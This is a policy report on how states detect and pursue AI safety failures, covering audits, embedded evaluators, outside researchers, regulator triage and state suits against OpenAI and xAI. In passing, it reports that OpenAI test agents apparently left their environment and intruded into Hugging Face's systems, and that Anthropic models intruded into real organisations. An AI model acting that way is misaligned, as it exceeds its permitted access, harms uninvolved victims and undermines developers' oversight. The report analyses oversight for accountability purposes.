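Independent audits have failed to prevent disasters in other industries. In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, was certified as meeting an international standard on working conditions. A fire there the following month killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), a study of thousands of factory audits, found that auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Factories may have improved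 between visits, but familiarity may also have made auditors less critical.

Business groups also object to the timing. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was premature because AI auditing had no objective standards. She expected a register without such standards to create distrust. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 in Illinois gives the field about a year and a half from the bill's passage to develop the necessary expertise.

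Supporters of auditing compare it to financial audits, which investors rely on even though auditors can miss a fraud as large as Enron's. The Gujarat experiment is a stronger argument for auditing, because it largely fixed audits that had already become a formality. An audit also creates a signed record, so if an Illinois auditor reports that a developer departed from its framework, the attorney general has much of the evidence needed to seek a penalty. A developer that expects this may be more careful.

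This reply is convincing for facts that someone else can check, such as whether a test took place, but less so for the quality of the framework, because the Illinois audit measures a company against promises it chose itself. A developer might respond to stricter audits by promising less.

Even when facts can be checked, an auditor needs a reason to report bad news. Suppose that an honest report would cost an auditor a contract renewal worth $500,000 in profit. If the state re-checks one audit in five and always finds what the auditor left out, the auditor still gains by staying silent unless getting caught costs more than $2.5 million. The Illinois law sets no penalty for an auditor who leaves something out. There are so few large developers that the state could afford to re-check part of every audit, as federal surveyors do for a sample of nursing homes. The penalty needed to deter omissions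 would then fall towards $500,000, but only if the re-checks covered the parts where the auditor had left something out.

### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit may also come too late. OpenAI's agents spent days inside Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and an auditor who arrived the next spring could only have reconstructed what happened. An evaluator working inside the company could notice a weak sandbox before a test begins, or hear that managers plan to shorten a safety review.

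Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed his company to accept them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. On 29 September, both companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor and a board committee for each signatory. The accord is voluntary, and an external auditor need not work inside the company, so signing it did not fulfil the earlier commitment to embedded evaluators.

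In a stronger version of this idea, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, where they can watch daily operations and walk into the control room. The commission chooses and employs them, and normally moves them to another plant within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An AI developer's promise to accept evaluation offers less security, because the company can withdraw it and may be able to choose an evaluator it finds easy to work with.

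Even with access, an embedded evaluator who reported only to managers might improve the company's safety but would tell regulators nothing new. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover people who work for an outside evaluator, so they could be sued for reporting a serious failure to the state unless the agreement expressly allowed them to report it.

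## Detection by outside researchers, victims and watchdog groups

Outsiders can find a safety failure without the company's consent if the failure leaves evidence outside the company. Researchers can test products already on sale, victims can notice attacks on their own systems, and watchdog groups can compare what a company promised with what it later published. None of them has to report their findings to the regulator, so whether the state hears from them depends on their interest, their funding and sometimes luck.

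### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The engineers who exposed Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud weren't looking for it. Tests in Europe had found that diesel cars driven on ordinary roads emitted too much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a pollutant linked to smog and respiratory illness. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, so it decided to test diesel cars sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter.

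Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) did the work at West Virginia University and describe it in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*. The council paid about $69,000. The team had planned to test cars around its campus and in northern Florida, but went to southern California to find suitable ones. There it could also use a laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator. One of the engineers, Thiruvengadam (2019), later said that serendipity "played a major role".

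In spring 2013 the team drove three cars through California's cities and hills, measuring the exhaust with portable instruments. CARB's laboratory also ran the official test on two of the cars, on rollers. The results appeared a year later in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, by Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014).

| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the federal limit | NOx in CARB's laboratory |
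|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route (about 10 times) | Not tested |

Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for faults and found none. They did not accuse anyone of cheating. In their report, they identified the cars only by letter and warned that results from three cars might not apply to others.

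The Volkswagens contained a "defeat device", software that recognised the emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. The software could recognise the test because regulators publish the exact pattern of speeds that a car must follow. According to a federal indictment of six employees, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the Second Superseding Indictment charging six VW executives and employees* (2017), engineers began designing the software in 2006. Prosecutors alleged that when engineers explained it to two managers in 2012, both told them to destroy the document they had used. Many people inside Volkswagen therefore knew about the software, but regulators learned of the problem from outsiders who had measured the cars' emissions.

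CARB began investigating in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a voluntary recall that December to update the software. According to its compliance letter to Volkswagen, CARB started testing updated cars in May 2015 to see whether the recall had worked. Its engineers ran a laboratory test that repeated one section of the official test, and also measured emissions on the road. Emissions were still too high, and in July CARB gave the results to Volkswagen and the EPA.

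By then Volkswagen needed approval to sell its 2016 diesel cars. Manufacturers must get a certificate from the EPA and, to sell in California, another from CARB, according to the Justice Department's plea agreement with a Volkswagen contractor. Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, later admitted that his superiors had told him to get CARB's approval for more sales without disclosing the cheating, according to the Justice Department. The agencies refused to approve the 2016 cars until the company explained the emissions. At a meeting with CARB in August, another employee defied instructions and revealed that the cars behaved differently during tests. On 3 September 2015, the company formally admitted using a defeat device.

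CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* made the case public on 18 September and gave the number of cars as roughly 482,000. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports the federal penalties that followed.

### What the state needed to use the finding

Volkswagen's admission came almost 16 months after the university published its report, and the report alone might never have led to it. CARB had a laboratory that could repeat the measurements and engineers who could design a test that the software would not recognise. Without them, the agency would have struggled to reject Volkswagen's successive technical excuses.

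The power to withhold approval was probably decisive. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted the defeat device only after it became clear that the agencies would not certify the 2016 cars. Until then, the company could keep selling cars while it delayed. Once approval depended on an explanation, further delay would cost it sales.

Still, CARB had had all of this since the first of these cars went on sale in 2008, and the cars had passed. The university gave it a reason to test differently. CARB then told manufacturers that it would use what it called enhanced testing procedures on other modern diesels. By November 2015 it had screened an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger engines, according to its second letter to the company (CARB, 2015). The two agencies accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices in those engines as well.

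California's AI regulators have much less power and testing capacity. A developer doesn't need approval from Cal OES or the attorney general to release a model, and SB 53 doesn't create a state testing laboratory. The law does provide for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which might one day help researchers test models, but only if the Legislature funds it. If a university found that a model didn't meet its developer's promises, the attorney general could hire experts and ask a court for an order under the Unfair Competition Law. The developer could keep selling the model while the court considered the request, so it would have less reason than Volkswagen to explain itself quickly.

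### The order of disclosure in the Hugging Face intrusion

The public first learned of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face from the company itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the AI agents' last recorded action. Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as one of the first documented attacks of its kind.

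According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on the same day that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It acknowledged this publicly within days. In a letter to the company on 4 August, a group of state attorneys general criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated, citing articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The news coverage gave these states enough information to start asking questions, whether or not OpenAI had a duty to report the intrusion to California.

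Hugging Face, an unusually capable victim, used AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion but still could not identify the attacker. If OpenAI had not connected the attack to its own test, investigators might have had a detailed account of a crime but no suspect. Other victims may not be able to detect or reconstruct an intrusion. Anthropic found its models' three intrusions into real organisations by searching its own logs, which suggests that the victims had not noticed the intrusions or had not traced them to Anthropic.

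Victims may also prefer to keep quiet, since news of a break-in can drive customers away. California requires a business to notify the attorney general if a breach exposes certain personal information about more than 500 residents. An AI agent that stole only test answers or source code would not trigger that duty. The victim could use Cal OES's public reporting form, but SB 53 does not require it to.

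### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group can sometimes find a possible violation by reading what a developer publishes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used OpenAI's own publications to allege that the company had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are and sets safeguards for each level. In the system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The company lacked definitive proof that the model had reached that level and applied the label as a precaution.

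The Midas Project argued that the "High" label required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived people or sabotaged safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. If so, OpenAI had departed from its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI acknowledged the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from its tests and its internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so in its view the safeguards did not apply.

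This defence has two parts, and outsiders can judge the first much better than the second. Anyone can read the framework and decide whether it supports OpenAI's interpretation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and told his followers that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. That complaint is reasonable because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers have less need to make such public changes if they can explain an ambiguous promise after the fact.

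It is harder to determine whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That casts some doubt on OpenAI's conclusion, but a high ranking does not show that a model crossed a threshold in OpenAI's framework. Anyone investigating further would need the full test results and what the internal experts wrote before the release.

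California's attorney general could demand those records in an investigation. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 doesn't require the office to answer a complaint from the public or explain why it has dropped one, so The Midas Project may never learn from the state whether it identified a real violation or misread the framework.

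### What outsiders cannot see or test

Outside researchers usually study models that the public can use. Developers often use a more capable model internally for weeks or months before release, and may never release it. Researchers without access to such a model can't check whether it deceives its developers or whether staff have ignored the safety framework. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reached the open internet and then stopped without damaging anything, outsiders would probably have had nothing to find.

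Even a public model is harder to investigate than a car, because a developer can suspend the account of someone who tests its model, whereas Volkswagen could not stop a university from testing a Jetta. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which safety researchers may have to make. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that such terms, and the threat of suspension or legal action, discourage independent research. It proposed that developers promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find.

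Developers have some reason to be wary of outside researchers, since an attacker could claim to be one. Disclosure rules would help separate the two, for example by requiring researchers to tell the developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. But if the developer alone decides who counts as a genuine researcher, it can exclude its harshest critics.

A researcher's finding may also be impossible to repeat, because a developer can change an online model overnight or withdraw it. CARB, by contrast, could obtain another Passat of the same model year. Unless the developer keeps the old version of the model and lets the state examine it, the researcher's saved transcripts may be the only evidence left.

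### Whether private parties can sue

Watchdog groups and victims mostly can't enforce the AI laws themselves when the state does nothing. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty under California's SB 53, though an employee who suffers retaliation can sue over it. New York and Illinois also let only state offices enforce their safety duties and give the public no right to sue over violations.

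California's Unfair Competition Law may let private parties sue over a violation of SB 53 if they lost money or property because of it. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this loss requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from the cost of preparing the lawsuit. A group like the Midas Project might therefore qualify if it had diverted staff to deal with a developer's broken promise. The developer would argue that the Legislature reserved enforcement of SB 53 for the attorney general. A successful plaintiff could get a court order or the return of money, but not damages or civil penalties.

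Victims can also sue under laws that aren't specific to AI. A company could sue a developer for negligence if the developer's AI agent damaged its systems, and customers in all three states can sue over deceptive practices that cost them money. These suits require harm, so they are little use when a developer skips a safety test and no harm results.

Private lawsuits can give regulators information that a company has withheld, because each side can demand the other's documents. In the late 1990s the lawyer Robert Bilott represented a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying near a landfill owned by the chemical company DuPont. The documents he obtained showed what DuPont knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, and in 2001 he sent the EPA a letter of more than 900 pages. The agency later accused DuPont of failing to report evidence of the chemical's risks, and the company settled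 for $16.5 million in 2005. Bilott could get the documents because his client could sue over the dead cattle, but a watchdog group that suspects an AI developer of hiding a failure may have no injury to sue over and no right to see the files.

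## How regulators choose which reports to pursue

A report of a safety failure usually has little effect unless a state office decides to pursue it, no matter who made the report. Staff decide through triage, sorting incoming reports into those they will pursue, defer or drop.

### From inbox to closed file

Triage starts when someone logs the report, ideally where colleagues can find it and connect it with earlier reports about the same company. In California, a report about an AI developer might arrive through Cal OES's portal, the attorney general's hotline for covered employees, or the attorney general's public web page. The attorney general's office has used that page to ask for information about OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without*. If the offices keep separate logs, nobody may notice that three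 vague reports concern the same model.

Staff then check jurisdiction, meaning whether the law covers the company and the event, and whether their office can act. The answer can differ between offices. Cal OES concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, while the attorney general investigated it and sued OpenAI. So an office that lacks jurisdiction over a report should pass it to one that may have jurisdiction.

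Next, staff judge how credible and how severe the report is. A rough rule for ranking reports is:

priority = chance that the report is true × harm that the state could prevent ÷ staff time needed

Under this rule, a report that a model helps people build weapons can deserve attention before one about a transparency report published a week late, even if the first has a 5% chance of being true and the second is almost certainly true.

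Quick checks greatly reduce the staff time needed to handle reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office receives 50 reports a year and five describe real violations. If a full investigation takes 200 working days, investigating every report would take 10,000 days, or about 45 people working all year. Now suppose that staff first spend two days checking each report, then investigate only those that seem credible, which include four of the five real violations and nine of the 45 other reports. The checks and the 13 investigations would take 2,700 days, or about 12 people working all year. But the office would dismiss one of the five real violations without investigating it.

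A supervisor then assigns each remaining report to an investigator, whose experience affects what they find. Finally, someone closes the file, with or without a penalty.

SB 53's yearly summaries need not include figures on AI reports that are waiting or were dropped. The attorney general's department does publish detailed figures on another of its backlogs, a list of people who appear to own guns illegally. The California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) shows that the list held 27,199 people who were not in prison at the start of 2026, and that the department added 12,035 people during 2025 and removed 10,746. The department classed 16,306 of the 27,199 cases as "pending", meaning that it had exhausted its leads.

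Neither California office appears to have published its criteria for sorting AI reports. In November 2026, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how to triage incident information among the design choices facing the state.

### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, then investigated why the agency had missed a fraud that people had been reporting for 16 years. His team searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), his office's 477-page report, presents the findings.

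In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), Kotz told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff. The SEC had opened two investigations and three examinations (inspections of a firm's records and trading), but had never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

| Received | Source | Allegation | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about an associate of Madoff | An unregistered company offered "100%" safe investments, all placed through Madoff | One investigation and one examination, focused on the associate |
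| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst | Madoff's returns were impossible; the 2005 version gave about 30 warning signs | An investigation, mostly about registration and disclosure |
| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Madoff did not seem to trade options in the volume he claimed | An examination focused on a different offence |
| April 2004 | Emails that SEC examiners found at another firm | Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trades | A nearly identical examination by another office |
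| October 2005 | An anonymous investor | Madoff might be running a massive, sophisticated scheme | No inquiry of its own |
| December 2006, with more detail in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff mixed a client's money with other funds and kept two sets of records | No inquiry of its own |

The people who handled these complaints often lacked relevant experience. Three staff members handled Markopolos's 2005 complaint, according to International Business Times' *SEC contrite for failure to uncover Madoff*. Two were relatively senior, but none had ever investigated a Ponzi scheme. They discounted Markopolos because he was a competitor of Madoff's rather than an employee or investor.

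SEC investigators could have checked many of Harry Markopolos's claims about Bernard Madoff without trusting him, though it was reasonable to wonder about a competitor's motives. He argued, for example, that Madoff was reporting an unrealistic volume of options trades. State officials will face the same problem if one AI developer reports another. They should first ask whether they can check the claim, and worry about the motive mainly when they can't.

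The examiners also looked for the wrong offence. In 2004 and 2005, two teams concentrated on front-running, in which a trader uses knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. Neither team knew that the other was examining Madoff until he told one team that he had already given the information it wanted to the other.

The SEC came close to discovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992 it wanted records from the company that held securities for Wall Street firms, but got them from Madoff instead. In one of the later examinations, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data, but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. Kotz's consultants concluded that the data would have been enough to expose the scheme. In the other later examination, a financial institution replied that Madoff's account showed no activity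 for the period in question, and the official who received the reply did nothing with it.

SEC staff closed their examinations of Madoff with many questions unanswered. He had to register as an investment adviser in 2006, but the SEC unit that examined advisers never examined him before he confessed.

Kotz found no evidence that personal ties or senior officials had influenced this work, so inexperience and poor follow-up are more likely explanations. Deference to Madoff because of his prominence may also have contributed. In *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said that staff had deferred more to Madoff than to the people who reported him.

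The failed inquiries helped Madoff, who told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him. A developer could use a closed state inquiry the same way.

Kotz had the benefit of hindsight, because he started with a complaint he knew was true. The SEC may have received equally detailed complaints that were wrong, and the Madoff case can't show how often its triage worked. But the checks the SEC skipped were easy enough that it should have made them even without knowing the complaint was true.

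AI regulators should seek evidence that the developer does not control. This will often be harder than it was for the SEC, because no central depository records what an AI model does. A cloud company may have logs of the computers that ran the model, and a victim may have logs of an attack. If a manager cancelled a safety test, the only evidence may be the company's records and what its employees can report. A regulator may also understand a complaint and still not act on it, as apparently happened with the Theranos complaint to New York's health department.

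### Staff and money for AI cases

In February 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said he was building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" and adding in-house expertise. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) gives no figures for the program's staff or budget, and his office does not appear to have published any.

The best guide to what such a programme needs is SB 69, a failed bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would have required the attorney general to build expertise in AI. According to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, estimated that it would need 28 positions and $7 million a year, and said it could not carry out the bill without new money.

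The bill had almost no visible opposition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) records that it passed the Senate 35 to 0. Two Assembly committees then approved it unanimously. The Appropriations Committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69*, and it died there. Legislators evidently supported the idea of an expert office but were reluctant to fund it.

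The estimate of about $250,000 per position seems realistic. In May 2026 the same department asked for $4.1 million to add 16 antitrust positions, or about $256,000 each (Eichelberger, 2026, *Calif. DOJ wants to add 16 limited-term positions to antitrust staff*). But not all of SB 69's 28 positions would have been for AI investigators, because the department planned to spread them across its consumer, criminal, legal-advice and administrative divisions.

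The AI programme's $7 million would have been about 0.5% of the $1.3 billion budget the governor proposed for the department in 2026–27. The bureau that regulates firearms received about ten times that $7 million in 2025–26.

Bonta could assign existing lawyers to AI cases, since the department has nearly 6,000 authorised positions. But the California Department of Justice's *2025 SLAA Report* (2025) also lists climate change, housing, health care and hate crimes among his priorities. In September 2026 he called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority" and said it was "all hands on deck" (Cheng, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Moving lawyers between teams may be enough for one large lawsuit, but handling a steady flow of technical reports requires people who read them every week.

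Cal OES is also a large organisation, but its capacity for AI work is unknown. The governor's proposal for 2026–27 would give it $3 billion and 1,914 positions (California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, 2026). Most of the money passes through its grant programmes, including disaster aid, and the totals don't show how many people read AI incident reports. The office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

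New York's new office starts work under the RAISE Act in January 2027, and its staff size and budget do not seem to be public. It will be part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers, so it may be able to borrow experienced examiners, though few of them are likely to have tested an AI model.

More money would not guarantee better triage. Shelby doubted that extra funding would have fixed the SEC, because he thought it couldn't use the information it already had. The reply about Madoff's inactive account supports his view, since following it up would have cost almost nothing. But staff decided not to send the other letter because they thought reviewing the data would take too long, and a larger team might have sent it.

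### What California's privacy law suggests

California's privacy law gives a rough idea of how many cases a new state law produces. The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020, and the attorney general could enforce it from July of that year. A separate privacy agency, which voters created in November 2020, gained its own enforcement powers in 2023. The table shows the number of settlements and fines that the two offices announced in the law's first six years, excluding fines under a separate law on data brokers.

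| Year | Attorney general | Privacy agency |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | None | None |
| 2022 | Sephora, $1.2 million | None |
| 2023 | None | None |
| 2024 | DoorDash, $375,000; Tilting Point Media, $500,000 | None |
| 2025 | Healthline, $1.55 million; Sling TV, $530,000; Jam City, $1.4 million | Honda, $632,500; Todd Snyder, $345,178; Tractor Supply, $1.35 million |

The attorney general averaged one case a year under a law that covers many thousands of businesses, and payments totaled about $5.6 million. Cases have become more frequent and payments have grown, with Disney agreeing to pay $2.75 million in February 2026.

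These numbers leave out enforcement that never produced a public case. Until 2023 the attorney general had to give a business 30 days to fix a violation before taking action. Bonta announced in July 2021 that three-quarters of the businesses his office had notified had fixed their violations.

AI enforcement has begun faster. Bonta was investigating xAI within weeks of SB 53 taking effect and sued OpenAI before the year ended. But both matters had already received worldwide publicity, so they offer little evidence of how his office would handle an obscure but serious report. Judging by the privacy record, a state may pursue only one or two such reports a year at first, even if it receives dozens.

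### Why priorities differ among states

States often enforce the same standards very differently. In *EPA Must Improve Oversight of State Enforcement* (2011), the EPA's inspector general reviewed state enforcement of federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste. Many states missed national enforcement goals, and performance varied widely. Louisiana had the lowest enforcement activity in its EPA region. The inspector general attributed this to a lack of resources, natural disasters and a culture in which people expected the state agency to protect industry.

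Differences in enforcement can also reflect differences in pollution, so a comparison of states can't isolate the effect of local politics or economic interests. *The determinants of federal and state enforcement of workplace safety regulations* (2014), by Juergen Jung and Michael Makowsky, comes closer to isolating these effects. It covers 1.6 million workplace-safety inspections from 1990 to 2010. Some states run their own inspections, while federal inspectors inspect workplaces in others.

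When local unemployment rose, state inspectors recorded fewer violations, including fewer serious ones. Federal inspectors' findings varied less with the local economy. This contrast suggests that state inspectors go easier on employers when jobs are scarce. Workplaces might also become safer in a recession, perhaps because they are less busy, but that should affect what federal inspectors find too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the states that run their own programmes may differ in other ways.

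Jung and Makowsky also found that regulators treated larger companies more leniently and that fines were lower under Republican presidents. Economic interests and party politics may therefore affect enforcement even when the safety rules stay the same.

California has an unusually strong economic interest in its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The newspaper says this money helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus.

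The word "surplus" makes the budget look healthier than it is. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) projected balanced budgets for two years and $29.1 billion in reserves. But the enacted budget spends $251 billion from the General Fund against $237 billion in revenue and depends on carried-over money, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget*. The caucus is a critic of the governor, but its point that the state relies on AI-related taxes is fair. Between January and the final budget, expected revenue over three years rose by $18 billion, or about 8% of one year's revenue, though the caucus doesn't separate AI's share of the increase.

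A $1 million penalty would not threaten the revenue a state gets from a developer, but an order to stop training or selling its main model might, or a dispute that drove the company out of the state. Economic dependence may therefore discourage strong remedies more than it discourages small fines.

Bonta still sued OpenAI in November. California voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, who proposes the budget. Bonta therefore has less responsibility than the governor for the state's finances, and he can gain politically from confronting a powerful company. One lawsuit can't show whether his office has been more cautious in other cases.

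Attorneys general in both parties have made AI a priority. In August 2025, 44 of them signed a letter warning AI companies about harm to children. William Tong, Connecticut's Democratic attorney general, told Reuters that AI and social media were "the consumer protection fight of our time". He expected it to be bigger than the fight over opioids. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, has pursued OpenAI.

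This agreement is strongest on chatbots and children, where there are identifiable victims and parents who vote. A report that a company skipped a test for weapons risks has neither. An elected attorney general might reasonably put an injured child first, but the same preference could leave catastrophic risks a low priority until serious harm occurs.

### Federal pressure on state choices

Federal pressure may push states further towards child-safety cases. The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws directed officials to propose federal legislation that would override state laws the administration considered harmful but leave child-safety laws in place. A state that pursues a chatbot company over harm to a child therefore runs less risk of a federal dispute than one that enforces a duty to publish a safety framework.

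So far, federal pressure has affected state legislators, such as those in Colorado and Utah, more visibly than attorneys general. Colorado gave way before any court ruled, so the dispute did not establish how far federal officials can block state AI laws without an act of Congress. Its retreat may still encourage the Justice Department to threaten other states, because a legislature can give way without a ruling.

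Bonta sued OpenAI almost a year after the order. The Los Angeles Times reports that his claims include public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. These come from general laws, which are harder to attack as burdensome regulation of AI. Reuters reported that he has also argued publicly against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI, citing its gridlock. Federal pressure hasn't stopped state enforcement, though it may influence which laws a state uses.

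It can also use up staff. If the US Justice Department challenged SB 53, the state attorney general's lawyers would have to defend the law in one court while enforcing it in another. Reduced federal enforcement also adds work, which Eichelberger reports is why the state's justice department wanted more antitrust staff. Complex antitrust cases need some of the same skills as AI cases, such as questioning expert witnesses and searching millions of company documents.

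### How much discretion to allow

A small office needs some freedom to choose which reports to pursue. If it had to investigate them in the order they arrived, a report about a developer's late paperwork could delay a case about an escaped model. The Gujarat experiments suggest that experienced officials are much better than random visits at finding the worst polluters. Discretion also lets an office respond to new dangers when AI models change faster than its written priorities.

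Discretion can let officials choose badly, or for bad reasons, without anyone noticing. SEC staff used their judgement to dismiss Markopolos, and state workplace inspectors appear to have used theirs to spare employers during hard times, though neither group had to take a bribe or break a rule to do so.

AI officials may also get little feedback on their choices. If an office pursues five reports out of 50, it learns whether those five were true but may never learn about the other 45, so it could have a high success rate and still have dropped the most serious case of the year. Gujarat's inspectors returned to many of the same plants, and researchers could measure pollution at plants the inspectors had neglected. Outsiders can't check confidential reports about AI models in this way, so the state would have to re-examine some of the reports it rejected to find out how good its judgement is.

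## State investigations and lawsuits against OpenAI and xAI

Once a state office decides to pursue a report about an AI developer, it has to find out what happened and get the company to change. In 2026, state attorneys general tried to do this with OpenAI and xAI. Florida sued OpenAI in June, eight states sued it in October, and California sued it in November. California also investigated xAI over sexual images people made with its chatbot, Grok. The states' allegations are still unproven.

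### From a letter to a court order

The table lists an attorney general's main tools, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What it can compel | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Nothing | Ignore it |
| Cease-and-desist demand | Nothing until a court agrees | Refuse, and wait for a lawsuit |
| Investigative subpoena | Documents, written answers and testimony, if necessary through a court | Object to the scope, claim legal privilege, answer slowly |
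| Lawsuit | Evidence under a judge's supervision; penalties and orders if the state wins | Ask for dismissal, dispute the facts, appeal |
| Temporary injunction | A change in conduct while the lawsuit continues | Argue that the state will probably lose or that the order would do too much harm |
| Settlement with monitoring | Whatever the company agreed to, with an outsider checking | Refuse to sign, or negotiate weaker terms |

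Warning letters are quick and inexpensive to send, but they may change little. In August 2025, attorneys general sent a letter about chatbots and children to 12 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. Less than five months later, California was investigating xAI over sexual images of women and children.

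Fifteen attorneys general, including Iowa's, sent OpenAI a cease-and-desist demand on 3 August 2026, two weeks after the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. They asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it would run them responsibly. No court had ordered this, so OpenAI was free to refuse.

The 15 attorneys general also told OpenAI to keep 11 categories of records, including any earlier warnings about its agents, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. The request to keep records probably had more legal effect than the request to stop testing, because a company must generally preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. After this letter, OpenAI could hardly deny that it expected one, and a judge could penalise it for destroying the records.

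Relying on published accounts let the attorneys general act before they had investigated much, but it also meant they could get details wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, when the company had only been testing it.

An investigative subpoena orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions before anyone has sued. California's attorney general can issue one without a judge's approval or evidence that the company broke the law. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* cautions that the OpenAI subpoena was not a finding of wrongdoing.

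A company can object that an attorney general's demands for information are too broad, or hand over very little and wait. The attorney general must then ask a court to order compliance, and the company can be punished for contempt only if it disobeys that order. Judges usually grant the order if the inquiry is within the state's powers and the demands are specific and reasonably relevant, but this takes time.

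A lawsuit gives the state better access to evidence because witnesses must answer questions under oath and a judge can punish a party that withholds documents. But the company can first ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that it broke no law even if all the state's allegations are true.

Because a lawsuit can take years, the state may ask for a temporary injunction. A California judge weighs the state's chance of winning against the harm the injunction would do. The judge normally presumes that the public's interest outweighs the company's if the law authorises an injunction and the state shows that it will probably win. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

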